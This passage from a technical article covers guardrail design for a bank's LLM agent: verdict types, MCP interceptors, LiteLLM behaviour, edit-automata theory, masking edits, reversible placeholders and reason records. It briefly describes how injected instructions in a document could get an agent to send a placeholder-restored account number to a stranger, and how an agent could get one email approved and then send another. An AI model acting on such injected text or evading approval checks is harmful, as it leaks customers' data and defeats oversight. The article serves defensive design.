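The split is awkward for a guardrail that needs to both modify and block. Suppose A should mask a few account numbers but stop an email that contains a thousand, which is probably a leak of the customer database. Under the MCP proposal, A's author would write a mutator to mask the numbers and a validator to count them, and both would search the same text. If the mutator ran first, the validator would have nothing left to count. The mutator could refuse the email by failing on purpose, but the host would have trouble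 telling this from a bug. *chain* (2026), a package in one of the proposal's early implementations that runs several interceptors, has separate outcomes for a failed validation, a failed mutation and a timeout. A mutator's deliberate refusal would presumably count as a failed mutation.

In the Go implementation of the proposal, a validator returns its result and any error as two separate values, so the host can tell a crash from a refusal. The types still permit both values at once, or neither, so the host needs a rule for those cases (Go programmers normally check the error first). The result itself can also be inconsistent. The refusal in the WorkOS example has both a `valid` field and a severity, and a buggy validator could mark a result as valid but give it the severity "error".

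The proposal is some way from being a standard. In late November, Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions* still listed the interceptor repository as an example of experimental work. Experimental work may change at any time, and revisions need not be compatible with each other, so implementers should pin their code to one revision. The next stage, beta, requires an accepted proposal and at least one reference implementation in an official toolkit. Becoming stable after that requires a second proposal, two independent implementations that work together, and a conformance test. Model Context Protocol's index of proposals suggests that the interceptor work has not yet reached beta.

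### A type that rules out contradictions

A tagged union is a type whose values each belong to exactly one of several record types, with a label (the tag) to show which. Each record type has only the fields that make sense for it. In TypeScript, which is JavaScript with types, a union for guardrail verdicts could look like this:

```typescript
type ToolCall = { tool: string; arguments: object };
type Context = { user: string; trace: string };

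type Verdict<P> =
  | { verdict: "allow" }
  | { verdict: "flag"; reason_code: string }
  | { verdict: "modify"; reason_code: string; payload: P }
  | { verdict: "block"; reason_code: string; feedback?: string }
  | { verdict: "ask"; reason_code: string; question: string };

type Guardrail<P> =
  (payload: P, context: Context) => Promise<Verdict<P>>;

type EmailCheck = Guardrail<ToolCall>;
```

`P` stands for the type of payload, so a guardrail that receives a tool call can only return a tool call as its payload. The question mark makes a field optional, and `Promise` means the answer may arrive later. Only `modify` has a `payload` field, which is required. If A's code returns a block with a masked email, or a modification without one, the compiler reports an error before the code runs. If the designer later adds a sixth verdict, the compiler can also flag every place in the host that doesn't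 yet handle it.

The union has no member for errors. A guardrail that can't finish should raise an exception or return an error response, and the host should record a guardrail error. The union also has no verdict that ends the whole run, as OpenAI's `throwException` does. C can establish that a recipient is not on the list, but the host is better placed to determine whether the rest of the run can safely continue, so the operator can set particular reason codes to end the run.

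TypeScript doesn't check types at runtime, and a remote guardrail may be written in another language anyway. The host therefore has to validate each answer against a schema that has one alternative per verdict and rejects unknown fields. If the redactor sends "allow" together with a masked email, the host should treat the answer as a guardrail error rather than guess which part is correct. With a schema this strict, adding even a harmless field requires coordinating versions between the host and the guardrail.

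A check can return a result that fits the verdict type but is still wrong. For example, it can return `modify` with an unchanged email, or with an email that still contains the account number. The host can catch an unchanged email by comparing it with the original, but only tests can show whether the check masks account numbers correctly.

### Flagging, asking a person and returning feedback

The bank could manage with allow, modify and block. The other outcomes in the union are for cases where these would be too blunt.

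A flag lets the payload through unchanged and records a violation. It suits findings that are worth reviewing but not serious enough to justify stopping a customer, such as a message that B scores just under its limit for harmful content. LiteLLM's log entry for a flag contains the guardrail's name, whether it checked a request or a response, the reason, and any extra data the guardrail's author supplies. LiteLLM's monitoring page counts flagged requests separately from passed and blocked ones. If one guardrail flags a request and another blocks it, the request's overall status is "blocked". Without a flag verdict, B would have to return "allow" and record the finding in a separate log that the bank's operators might never check.

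The `ask` verdict passes the decision to a person. Suppose the accountant's address isn't on C's allow-list, but the customer typed it herself. C could return `ask` with the question "Send your fee summary to office@accountant.example?" *Crate adk_guardrail*, the documentation for a Rust toolkit, describes a less precise confirmation policy that decides by tool name alone, so it would require confirmation for every email or none.

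`ask` requires much more of the host than any other verdict. The host has to hold the call, perhaps for hours, and show the person exactly what will happen. It should tie the approval to that exact call, so that an agent can't get one email approved and then send a different one. It should also set a deadline and treat silence after that as a refusal. Some hosts can't do this, because a gateway usually has to answer a web request within seconds and an overnight batch job has nobody to ask. These hosts should treat `ask` as a block and tell plug-in authors that they do so.

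A block that includes feedback serves as a request to try again. The Rust toolkit returns a denial to the model as the tool's result, so that the model can correct the call and the run doesn't stall. OpenAI's sample check for secrets rejects a call with the message "Remove secrets before calling this tool." In an example from Degiorgio and Chan, a validator rejects an agent's answer if the research it cites doesn't exist, and notifies the agent.

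Feedback can be an optional field on a block verdict rather than a separate "retry" verdict, because the host treats the payload as it would in any other block and only has to pass the feedback to the agent afterwards. The host should limit the number of attempts, since each one requires another model call and another round of checks, and a guardrail that judges one call at a time can't detect that it is rejecting the fifth version of the same email. What the message should contain depends partly on how agents respond to feedback, and they don't always comply.

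### Should the guardrail or the configuration choose the action?

B could return "block", or it could return "harmful content, score 0.83" and leave the rest to the bank. An early and influential example of the second approach is Guardrails AI, an open-source Python library from 2023 for checking model output. Its validators return a pass or a fail. A fail includes an error message and sometimes a corrected value, and the developer who attaches the validator chooses what happens next through a setting called `on_fail`:

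| `on_fail` action | What the library does | Nearest verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `noop` | Returns the output and records the failure | Flag |
| `fix` | Substitutes the validator's corrected value | Modify |
| `filter` | Removes the failing part of structured data | Modify |
| `refrain` | Returns nothing | Block |
| `exception` | Raises an error | Block |
| `reask` | Calls the model again with the error message | Block with feedback |
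| `fix_reask` | Corrects the value, checks it again, and calls the model again if it still fails | Modify, then block with feedback |

A developer can attach a profanity detector with `noop` while testing and switch to `exception` for release without changing the detector. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification similarly separates the classifiers' evidence from the decision.

The main argument for reporting only a finding is that a detector's developer doesn't know where people will use it. The same violent paragraph may be unacceptable in a bank's support chat and normal in a tool for novelists. A guardrail that always blocks what it detects would need a different version for each customer.

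A partial solution is to let operators adjust a guardrail that still picks the action itself. LiteLLM's sample configuration passes a `threshold` of 0.8 to a remote guardrail. With a paid licence, a developer can also write a guardrail that reads such values from individual requests, such as the "success threshold" in LiteLLM's documentation. This is a risk for the bank, because whoever writes the request could then decide how strictly the guardrail checks it.

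The host can't always act on findings alone. To mask an account number, it needs the corrected text, and only A has located the number. This is why a failing validator in Guardrails AI can supply a corrected value, and why `fix` is useful only with validators that do. Scores are also hard to compare, since 0.8 from one classifier may mean something quite different from 0.8 from another. A configuration also has to cover every finding, so the bank's host needs a default for any new category that B's vendor adds in an update.

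A reasonable compromise is for the guardrail to return a full verdict and for the host to let operators override it by reason code:

```yaml
redactor:
  account_number_masked: modify
  bulk_account_numbers: block
classifier:
  mild_insult: flag
  default: block
```

If A returns `modify`, the host can override it and allow, flag or block the email instead. The host can also downgrade a `block` to a flag, but it can't change a `block` to a `modify`, because A never gave it a masked email. A guardrail that can repair a payload should therefore return the repaired version, even if its author expects most operators to block. The host should log both the verdict it received and the action it took. Otherwise an investigator who finds a harmful message marked "allowed" can't tell whether B missed it or an operator had switched that category off.

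### What the power to modify adds in theory

Computer scientists studied the difference between stopping and changing an action long before language models. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) showed that a monitor that watches a program's actions one by one and can only halt the program can enforce at most *safety properties*. These are policies for which every violation happens at a definite point, and nothing the program does afterwards can make the run acceptable again. "Never email an address outside the allow-list" is a safety property.

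A monitor that can only halt an agent cannot reliably enforce the rule "Every transfer must have a matching ledger entry." A run breaks this rule just after a transfer, but the agent's next action may be to write the entry. If the monitor halts the agent when it proposes the transfer, it may ruin a run that would have been fine. If it allows the transfer, the agent may stop without writing the entry.

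Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Edit Automata*, gave the monitor two further powers. Besides halting the program, an edit automaton can suppress a single action while the program continues, and it can insert actions of its own. It can enforce the ledger rule by holding the transfer back until the entry arrives:

| The agent proposes | The monitor lets out | The monitor still holds |
|---|---|---|
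| `transfer(50)` | Nothing | `transfer(50)` |
| `ledger_entry(50)` | `transfer(50)`, then `ledger_entry(50)` | Nothing |

If the agent stops after proposing the transfer, no money has moved and the rule is intact.

In the paper, a monitor must meet two requirements. Let σ be the sequence of actions the program proposes, M(σ) the sequence the monitor outputs, and P the policy.

- **Soundness:** for every σ, M(σ) satisfies P.
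- **Transparency:** if σ already satisfies P, then M(σ) is equivalent to σ.

A monitor that blocks everything is sound if doing nothing satisfies the policy, but it isn't transparent. Letting everything through makes a monitor transparent, but it isn't sound if a program might break the policy.

An edit automaton can meet both requirements for a very wide class of policies. The policy must allow the program to do nothing, and the monitor must be able to determine whether any finite sequence of actions is legal. The monitor holds back new actions until the sequence so far is legal, then releases them together. Its output is therefore legal, and it releases every action in a finite run that is legal as a whole.

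The monitor can enforce this wider range of rules only if it can delay actions. If it had to release each action of a legal run immediately, every beginning of a legal run would have to be legal too, which is not the case under the ledger rule.

An agent often needs the result of one action before it can take the next. If the transfer returns a reference number that the ledger entry must contain, the agent can't write the entry while the monitor is still holding the transfer. Ligatti and Reddy (2010), in *A Theory of Runtime Enforcement, with Results*, therefore studied monitors that have to return a result for each action before they receive the next one. Guardrails on tool calls usually have to do the same.

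The bank's redactor doesn't need `modify` to enforce its policy. "No full account number leaves the bank" is a safety property, so A could enforce it by blocking the email. Masking the number instead lets the customer get what she asked for. In most guardrails, `modify` is probably useful because it saves useful requests, not because it makes a new kind of policy enforceable. It also adds complexity, and MCP Hangar's design record lists the complexity of ordering mutators among the drawbacks of adopting the MCP proposal.

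Soundness and transparency don't capture this benefit, because transparency concerns only runs that already comply. A redactor that replaced the whole email with a blank page would satisfy both requirements as well as one that masks four digits. Bielova and Massacci (2011) raised this objection to the theory of edit automata in *Do You Really Mean What You Actually Enforced?* A designer also needs to require that a guardrail change no more than is necessary to comply with the policy.

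Transparency does help to separate guardrails from other mutators. One of Degiorgio and Chan's examples adds "he is from Malta" to a sentence that contains a social security number, without removing the number. Another adds an earnings calendar to a question about a company's shares. Neither addition repairs a violation. These mutators may be useful, but they fail a transparency test if they make such additions to text that already complies. In the MCP proposal, they have the same type as a redactor. The bank can test A for transparency by running A on many emails without account numbers and checking that every one comes back unchanged.

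Guardrails that rely on a model, like B and D, can't fully meet either requirement because they will miss some violations and stop some harmless requests. A designer can at best measure how often each happens, as Yu and colleagues did for false alarms on safe answers. C comes much closer because it compares an address with a list, so it can be sound and transparent for every email that reaches it.

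## Applying modifications without corrupting the content

When guardrail A returns `modify`, the host has to put the masked number into the email without damaging the rest of it. The difficulty depends on the format in which A returns the change.

| Format | What the guardrail returns | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole replacement | The complete payload after the change | Size, and no record of what changed | Content goes missing or changes by accident |
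| Spans | Positions in a text, with replacements | The host needs editing code | An edit lands in the wrong place |
| Patch | Operations on named fields | The same, plus a syntax for paths | An operation changes the wrong list item |

### Replacing the whole payload

The bank's redactor has so far returned the entire tool call with one field changed. This needs no special format, and the host only has to replace the old call with the new one. It is probably the best choice for a short email, but for a long conversation the redactor would have to send back hundreds of kilobytes to mask four digits, and the host would have to compare the two versions to find the change.

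Anything the guardrail fails to copy is lost. Suppose the bank adds a `cc` field to `send_email`, and A still builds its answer from the recipient, subject and body. The accountant's colleague never receives a copy, and no error appears. A's author can prevent this by copying the whole payload and editing only the text that needs masking. The host can also check that no field is missing.

Replacing the whole text is much riskier when a language model writes the new version, because the model has to reproduce everything it should leave alone. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, asked 19 models to edit documents from 52 fields of work and then reverse the edit, for example by splitting a ledger by expense category and merging it again. A perfect model would have returned the original. After one pair of edits, the three best models scored between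 94 and 97 out of 100 for similarity to the original. After ten pairs, they had corrupted 25% of the content on average. Masking a number is far easier than reorganising a ledger, and newer models may do better, but Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found that models significantly changed the meaning of essays even when asked to correct only the grammar.

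It is safer to have the model find the text and ordinary code change it. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes a system that does this to hide private data from model providers. A small local model can propose a line number, the exact text and its type, and the software accepts the proposal only if that text occurs in the input. This check rejects text the model invented but doesn't detect sensitive text it missed. On 30 test filenames, adding the model raised the share of sensitive names found from 40% to 100%, with a few false alarms.

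Some prompts identify a person through a description, such as "the CFO whose wife works at the competitor", and contain no name to mask. In *LLM-Redactor*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) had a local model rephrase such prompts and rejected any rewrite that kept fewer than 70% of the original's key technical terms. This check rejected 33 of 200 rewrites. In a smaller sample of 20 prompts, a judge model found that every prompt still identified the person or organisation even after redaction and rephrasing.

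### Editing text by position

A span gives a start, an end and a replacement. Counting usually begins at zero, and the end is the position just after the last character. Take this message:

```
My SSN is 123-45-6789, account 99887766
```

The social security number runs from 10 to 21 and the account number from 31 to 39, so a redactor could return:

```json
{
  "verdict": "modify",
  "reason_code": "identifiers_masked",
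  "edits": [
    { "start": 10, "end": 21, "replacement": "[SSN]" },
    { "start": 31, "end": 39, "replacement": "[ACCT]" }
  ]
}
```

All four positions refer to the original text. If the host applies the edits in the order listed, it first replaces 11 characters with five, which moves everything after them six places to the left. The account number now runs from 25 to 33, but the host still makes the other edit at 31 to 39:

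```
after 10–21:  My SSN is [SSN], account 99887766
after 31–39:  My SSN is [SSN], account 998877[ACCT]
```

Six of the eight digits are still there. The text is now only 33 characters long, but Python raises no error because it accepts a range that runs past the end. If the customer had written more after the number, the edit would have deleted some of that too.

The cure is to apply the edits from right to left:

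```
after 31–39:  My SSN is 123-45-6789, account [ACCT]
after 10–21:  My SSN is [SSN], account [ACCT]
```

An edit moves only the text to its right, so the positions of the remaining edits stay correct. In Python, this takes two lines:

```python
for e in sorted(edits, key=lambda e: e["start"], reverse=True):
    text = text[:e["start"]] + e["replacement"] + text[e["end"]:]
```

The host and the guardrail must also measure positions in the same unit. Most emoji count as one character in Python, two in JavaScript and four bytes in UTF-8. If the customer starts her message with an emoji, a guardrail in JavaScript reports every later position one too high for a host in Python. The host then leaves the first digit of the social security number visible and deletes the comma after the number.

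An interface should therefore specify the unit, and it can also let the host check each position. In LLM-Redactor, a span record contains the matched text as well as its start and end. The host can compare the matched text with the text at that position and reject the edit if they differ. But the guardrail's answer then contains the secret too, so the host must keep that answer out of its logs.

Detectors within one guardrail may mark overlapping text. In `anna.berg@example.com`, a name detector might mark 0–9 and an email detector 0–21. Agyemang and colleagues keep whichever match has the higher confidence. If that is the name, the result is `[NAME]@example.com`, which still reveals where Anna has her mailbox. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, instead merges overlapping spans when scoring redaction tools. The same approach makes a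 good rule for applying masks:

1. Sort the spans by their start.
2. If a span starts before the previous one ends, merge them into one span that covers both.
3. Use the replacement that belongs to the longest of the merged spans.

Overlapping redactions are merged, so spans 10–21 and 18–30 become 10–30, while 10–21 and 21–30 stay separate because they only touch. Merging sometimes hides a few harmless words, but that is usually a smaller mistake than exposing part of an address. Merging doesn't work for corrections. If two edits would put different text in the same place, the host can't determine which is right and should treat the answer as a guardrail error.

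### Patching named fields

JSON Patch, a format that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2013, describes a change to structured data as a list of operations. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software in containers, uses it for admission control. Before Kubernetes stores a new configuration, it can send it to outside services, and each service can refuse the configuration or return a patch. A patch for the bank's email would look like this:

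```json
[
  { "op": "test", "path": "/arguments/body",
    "value": "Fees on account 40718826 came to 31.50." },
  { "op": "replace", "path": "/arguments/body",
    "value": "Fees on account ****8826 came to 31.50." }
]
```

The `test` operation makes the whole patch fail if the body no longer matches what A inspected. A patch also leaves every other field unchanged, so the new `cc` field would remain. Because each operation names its field, the host can enforce a rule such as "A may change the body and nothing else" before applying the patch.

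Positions also shift in lists, because each operation applies to the result of the one before. Suppose an email has the attachments `fees.pdf`, `id-card.jpg`, `passport.jpg` and `logo.png`, numbered from 0, and a guardrail wants to remove 1 and 2. Once the host removes the identity card, the passport becomes number 1 and the logo number 2, so the host then deletes the logo and sends the passport. As with text, the guardrail should start from the end of the list.

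JSON Patch can't edit part of a string, so A has to return the whole body to mask four digits. For long texts, a designer could combine a path with a span:

```json
{ "path": "/arguments/body", "start": 16, "end": 24,
  "replacement": "****8826" }
```

In OpenAI's message format, which LiteLLM uses, the arguments of a tool call arrive as a string containing JSON, so the path `/arguments/body` doesn't exist until someone parses that string. A guardrail that edits the raw string can also make the JSON invalid, for example by inserting an unescaped quotation mark. The host should parse the arguments before it calls the guardrail and turn them back into a string afterwards.

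### How LiteLLM writes changes back

A host can respond very differently to similar mistakes in returned content, as in LiteLLM's rules. The gateway extracts the texts from a request into a plain list, and a remote guardrail must return a list that matches it one to one. Only the order links a text to its place in the request. If A skipped an empty entry, every later text would move up by one, and the customer's message might replace the bank's instructions.

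The documentation describes a likely mistake on the route for OpenAI's Responses format, where a guardrail returns one text per message although LiteLLM extracted a different number. LiteLLM then rejects the request with a 500 error that names the guardrail, and doesn't send the original text. This is a good way for a redactor to fail, because the customer loses an answer but her account number stays private. Counting the texts can't detect that two are in the wrong order, but an identifier for each text would solve that.

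A guardrail can also return complete messages with their roles, in a list called `structured_messages`. It should return one message for each it received, in the same order. If the list has a different length, LiteLLM replaces the whole conversation with it. If A received twelve messages and returned only the one it had changed, the model would get only that message, without the bank's instructions. Some guardrails may need to shorten a conversation, but an interface should require them to request a full replacement explicitly.

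Guardrails written as Python classes can fail more quietly. Their authors can edit `texts` and `tool_calls` in place, but LiteLLM ignores edits made in place to `structured_messages`. It uses that list only if the guardrail returns a different object:

```python
# LiteLLM ignores this edit
inputs["structured_messages"][1]["content"] = masked

# LiteLLM applies this one
rows = copy.deepcopy(inputs["structured_messages"])
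rows[1]["content"] = masked
inputs["structured_messages"] = rows
```

In the first version, printing `inputs` at the end of the method shows the masked text, even though the model provider receives the original. A test of a mutator therefore has to inspect what leaves the host.

### Changing a tool's arguments

LiteLLM's documentation for remote guardrails mentions changing tool arguments as a use of the API, but the documented response format has no field for tool calls. A host that supports such changes has to make sure the edited call still works.

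A tool's schema specifies the names and types of its arguments. If the fee lookup expects the account number as an integer, `****8826` doesn't match the schema. The host should check every edited call against the schema and treat a mismatch as a guardrail error. A call that passes this check can still be useless, since `"to": "[EMAIL]"` contains a valid string but not an email address.

A change can also fit the schema but change the call's meaning. *Crate adk_guardrail* has tool guardrails that may allow a call, deny it or narrow its arguments. An edit narrows a call if the new call can't do anything that the original couldn't. Cutting a fee lookup from 500 rows to 100 narrows it, as does removing one of an email's three recipients. Replacing a recipient with an allow-listed address does not, because the email now goes to someone the agent never chose.

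Removing an argument can widen the effect of a call. If a tool deletes files and the agent has set `older_than_days` to 30, a guardrail that drops this argument may cause the tool to delete everything. Narrowing a call can also produce an unacceptable result. Reducing a transfer from 500 to 100 moves less money, but it leaves the customer's bill only partly paid.

The bank could let guardrails mask text and narrow lookups. If a tool call needs any other change, the guardrail should block it and return feedback so that the agent can propose a new call. If the customer has to choose, the guardrail can return `ask`.

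The host needs to tell the agent about any change that affects what the agent says or does next. If the host cuts the lookup to 100 rows without telling the agent, the agent may add up those fees and give the customer the wrong total. The host can add a line to the tool's result, such as "Policy limited this lookup to 100 rows." After A masks an email, a similar note can stop the agent from telling the customer that the accountant has her full account number. The note should describe the change without repeating the removed value, because the note goes to the model.

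### Reversible placeholders

A runs only before `send_email` because the fee lookup needs the real account number. With a reversible placeholder, the host can hide the number from the model much earlier. It stores the real value in a table and gives the model a stand-in:

1. The customer types 40718826. The host stores it under `[ACCOUNT_1]` and sends the model only the placeholder.
2. The model proposes a fee lookup for `[ACCOUNT_1]`.
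3. The host puts the real number back and runs the lookup.
4. The result contains 40718826 again. The host finds the number in its table and inserts the same placeholder.
5. The model uses the placeholder in its answer, and the host restores the number for the customer.

The model provider never receives the number, but the host must not restore it everywhere. The lookup requires the full number and the customer may see it, while the email to the accountant should contain only the masked form. Without a rule for each destination, an instruction hidden in a document could cause the model to put `[ACCOUNT_1]` in an email to a stranger, and the host would fill in the number.

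Xia and Park restore values only for local tool calls. Their software checks that the placeholder is in the current session's table, has the expected type and stays within the permitted scope. It rejected all 64 invalid attempts they constructed. They warn that the system can't stop an attacker from using injected instructions to send data out.

Agyemang and colleagues keep the table for each request in memory and discard it after restoring the answer. If the process crashes before then, they can't restore the answer. They accept this because a copy on disk would be a worse leak than the one they are trying to prevent. The bank would need a table that lasts for a whole conversation, since the agent calls the model several times. If the bank runs several copies of its host, they all need access to the same table.

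The host is a better place for the table than a remote plug-in, because a plug-in that held it would collect every customer's account numbers. Spans work well here because they identify the exact text the host needs to store.

Restoring a value also depends on the model copying its placeholder correctly. Beskorovainyi tested this with two local models, which wrote a summary and a reply letter for each of 190 synthetic documents in English and 190 in Russian. His software tolerates small changes to a placeholder, such as a missing bracket. In English, it restored all but one placeholder across 760 answers, although the models had altered 65. In Russian, where names take different endings, it correctly restored only 94.6% of name placeholders with the worse model, and most of the errors were wrong forms of surnames.

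One of the models also produced over 100 placeholders that the software had never issued, such as `[ORG_2]` for an organisation the document didn't name. No table can resolve these, so the host should check the answer for leftover placeholders before showing it to anyone. Beskorovainyi built the software he tested, but he published the test documents and pass marks before the final run and reported the Russian failure.

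A customer might also type `[ACCOUNT_1]` herself. Agyemang and colleagues reduce the risk of such collisions by writing placeholders with Unicode brackets that people seldom type.

### Running a redactor twice

A redactor R is idempotent if running it on its own output changes nothing, so R(R(x)) = R(x) for every text x. Idempotence matters because a host may send the same content through a redactor many times. The bank's agent, for example, includes the earlier conversation in every model call.

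Suppose A replaces the word "account" and whatever word follows it with "[account number]":

```
original:  Fees on account 40718826 came to 31.50.
run 1:     Fees on [account number] came to 31.50.
run 2:     Fees on [[account number]] came to 31.50.
```

The replacement matches the pattern, so every run adds another pair of brackets. Mutators that add information have a similar problem, because a note appended on every run will soon fill the conversation.

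Idempotence follows from two conditions. If R's output always complies with the policy, and R returns compliant text exactly as it was (a strict form of transparency), then R has nothing left to change on the second run. If R fails the test, it has therefore either left a violation in the text or changed text that already complied. The test itself is short:

```python
def check_idempotent(redact, samples):
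    for text in samples:
        once = redact(text)
        assert redact(once) == once
```

The samples should include texts with several violations, texts with none, and texts that already contain the redactor's own markers. A redactor that does nothing would pass, so the author also needs to check that the account numbers are gone.

Retries raise a related problem because the host sends the same original text twice. LiteLLM advises operators to enable retries only if the guardrail is safe to call twice for the same input. A redactor that numbers placeholders with a counter might store one account as `[ACCOUNT_1]` and, after a retry, also as `[ACCOUNT_2]`. To avoid this, the redactor should look up the value in the table before it issues a new placeholder.

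### What redaction costs in usefulness

*On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück et al., 2026) reports tests of five models on 6,210 questions from 11 benchmarks. Each model answered every question twice, once in its original form and once with names and other details replaced by numbered placeholders such as `<LOC>-1`. The researchers put the original details back into the answers before scoring them. Most scores changed by a few points. But on RGB, which tests whether a model can answer from retrieved documents, GPT-4o mini's score fell from 0.80 to 0.32, and the other models lost between 0.22 and 0.44.

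The researchers also compared several ways of hiding the details, using GPT-4o mini. On MuSR, a test of reasoning in several steps, the scores were:

| What the model received | Score |
|---|---|
| Original text | 0.73 |
| Numbered placeholders | 0.70 |
| Only a category, such as `[CITY]` | 0.58 |
| The same marker for everything | 0.52 |

If every suspect in a murder mystery is called `[REDACTED]`, the reader can't tell them apart or solve the mystery. Numbered placeholders hide the names but keep the suspects distinct. Adding a sentence to tell the model about the anonymisation made no consistent difference.

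The bank would probably see a smaller drop in performance than these results suggest. The anonymisation tool replaced much more than personal data, including "Earth" and "Sun" in a question about eclipses, which the model then got wrong. The models are also old by 2026 standards, although the more capable ones in the study had the largest drops.

Redaction hardly affects some tasks. For example, a classifier can judge most human rights cases without the applicant's name. In *Redakto*, Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026) trained classifiers to predict from court documents whether a state had violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Each document contained 86 private details on average. One classifier scored 0.86 on the originals and between 0.84 and 0.86 on redacted versions, depending on the method.

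Redaction can badly reduce an agent's success rate, because the agent has to use the text it reads. Xia and Park gave four models 200 tasks that involved file paths and credentials. With the original text, the models completed between 93.5% and 100% of the tasks. With generic markers, every model fell to 2.5%, and with labelled placeholders they reached between 20.5% and 38.5%. Xia and Park's own method keeps the structure of a value, so `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf` becomes `[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf`. The model can still recognise a PDF in the legal folder, and success stayed between 89.5% and 100%. The tasks were synthetic and the researchers were testing their own method, but those limitations alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

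A redactor can also leave in what the task needs. In an experiment with 200 user descriptions, *PII-Bench* (2025) reports a usefulness score of 0.52 when the software masked all personal data and 0.89 when it masked only the data that the question didn't require. The selective masking still hid 83% of the personal data. But something has to decide what each question requires, and it will sometimes be wrong.

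For the bank, `****8826` is a sensible mask because the accountant can usually tell the customer's accounts apart by their last four digits. The bank should still run a set of typical requests with A switched on and off, and compare how many the agent completes.

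## Reporting reasons to users, agents and operators

Suppose the customer types her accountant's address correctly and it is on guardrail C's allow-list, but the model drops a letter and proposes an email to `office@acountant.example`. C blocks the call. Each reader of the reason needs something different from it:

| Reader | What the reader needs | For this block |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | What the bank refused, and what she can do next | "I couldn't send your email. Please check your accountant's address." |
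| Agent | What to correct | "Recipient not permitted. Check it against the customer's request." |
| Operator | The rule, score, threshold and version behind the verdict | `recipient_not_allowed`, from version 2.3.1 of the recipient check, no score |
| Auditor | A lasting record that still makes sense after the rules change | The operator's entry, with the version of the allow-list and a trace identifier |

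### Why one text field isn't enough

A script in LiteLLM blocks a request by calling `block(reason)` with a single string. In that format, C's author might write:

```
Recipient office@acountant.example not in allow-list 41
(closest match: office@accountant.example)
```

An operator could diagnose the problem from this at once, but the customer may not know what an allow-list is, and an attacker who had taken over the agent would learn an address that the bank trusts. Shortening the text to "This email could not be sent" makes it safe to show to anyone, but then the operator can't find the rule and the agent can't tell whether to change the recipient or the body.

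Free text also makes poor input for software. An alert that searches the log for "not in allow-list" stops working when someone rewords or translates the message. Google Cloud's *Class PolicyViolationDetails (2.12.0)*, a record from outside AI, keeps the policy's name and the rule's identifier separate from a message for the user, which programs are not supposed to parse. A similar Google record, for text that breaks a policy, also has a flag for whether the user can ask for an exemption and a key to quote in the request. The bank could do the same for a customer who wants to add an address to the allow-list.

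### A reason record for the bank

The verdict type for the bank has a reason code and optional feedback on every block. The full record for C's block adds what the other readers need:

```json
{
  "reason_code": "recipient_not_allowed",
  "public_message": "I couldn't send your email. Please check your accountant's address.",
  "feedback": "Recipient not permitted. Check it against the customer's request.",
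  "evidence": [{ "path": "/arguments/to", "start": 0, "end": 24 }],
  "severity": "medium",
  "guardrail": { "name": "recipient-check", "version": "2.3.1" },
  "policy_version": "allow-list-41",
  "duration_ms": 9,
  "trace": "t-58"
}
```

| Field | Who supplies it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Reason code | Guardrail | Counting, alerts and overrides |
| Public message | Host, looked up by reason code | Telling the customer what to do |
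| Feedback | Guardrail | Helping the agent correct the call |
| Evidence location | Guardrail | Finding the text at fault without copying it |
| Score | Guardrail, if it has one | Tuning the threshold |
| Severity | Guardrail, unless the operator overrides it | Deciding what to look at first |
| Guardrail name and version | Host | Finding the code that ran |
| Policy version | Guardrail | Finding the rules that applied |
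| Duration | Host | Spotting slow checks |
| Trace identifier | Host | Linking the block to the rest of the request |

The customer should receive only the public message, and the agent only the feedback. The host supplies the public message because the author of an outside plug-in doesn't know which language the customer speaks or how the bank addresses her. The host should show the message only after the agent has given up, since the customer typed the address correctly and the agent's second attempt may well succeed.

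C's record has no score, because an address is either on the list or not. A made-up score of 1.0 would look like a measure of confidence. For classifier B, the field should hold both the score and the threshold, such as 0.83 and 0.8. The host should log B's score even when B allows a message. Otherwise, an operator who wants to lower the threshold to 0.7 can't count the additional messages B would have blocked.

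The guardrail and its policy need separate version numbers because they change at different times. Suppose a customer complains on 20 October about a block on 2 October, and the bank has edited the allow-list three times between those dates. The code may still be 2.3.1, but the auditor needs list 41, the version in force on 2 October, to check whether the block was correct. For D, the version has to identify both the language model and the prompt, since a change to either can change the verdict.

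Evidence positions refer to the payload the guardrail received. If A has masked part of the body, B's positions refer to the masked text, so an operator who looks them up in the original email will find the wrong words. The bank therefore has to keep the version of the payload each guardrail checked, or at least be able to reconstruct it.

### How existing records compare

ContextForge is IBM's gateway for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). According to IBM's *Error Handling*, a plug-in that finds a violation returns a broad reason, a longer description, a code and a set of structured details. The gateway adds the plug-in's name, so one plug-in can't report a violation under another's name.

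IBM intends the description for both audit logs and users, so the same text has to serve two kinds of reader. IBM's example is "User attempted to access system configuration file outside allowed directory". An auditor would find that useful, but it sounds like an accusation to a user who mistyped a path.

LiteLLM's log entry for a flag, `guardrail_flagged`, lists the modes the guardrail is configured to run in. If the guardrail runs both before and after the model call, an operator can tell which run raised the flag from the direction of the payload. The Go package *chain*, from the MCP interceptor work, records which interceptor stopped the chain, why, and in which phase.

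| | LiteLLM's flag entry | ContextForge's violation | MCP chain's abort information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | None, though authors can add a category to the metadata | `code` | `type`: validation, mutation or timeout |
| Text | `reason` | `reason` and `description` | `reason` |
| Structured details | `metadata` | `details` | None |
| Guardrail | Name | Name | Name |
| Direction or phase | `input_type` | None | `phase` |
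| Duration | None | None | Total for the whole chain, in the surrounding result |

None of the three has a separate field for the version of the guardrail or the policy. The code in the MCP record is also too coarse for the bank, because "validation" would cover both a misspelled recipient and a harmful message. The surrounding result does contain each interceptor's result and counts of errors, warnings and informational findings.

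In LiteLLM, if one guardrail flags a request and another blocks it or fails, the request's overall status shows the block or failure instead of the flag. Suppose guardrail B flags 30 requests in a day and guardrail C blocks four of them. A search for flagged requests by overall status finds only 26, so an operator has to check the individual guardrail entries to count all of B's flags.

Some guardrails report no reasons. LiteLLM's */guardrails/apply_guardrail* describes how to call a guardrail directly and get its structured findings. If the guardrail reports no findings, LiteLLM returns an HTTP 422 error rather than reporting a pass. Field names vary by guardrail, so a program that reads findings from several guardrails may need to handle a different format for each.

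### Getting each part to its reader

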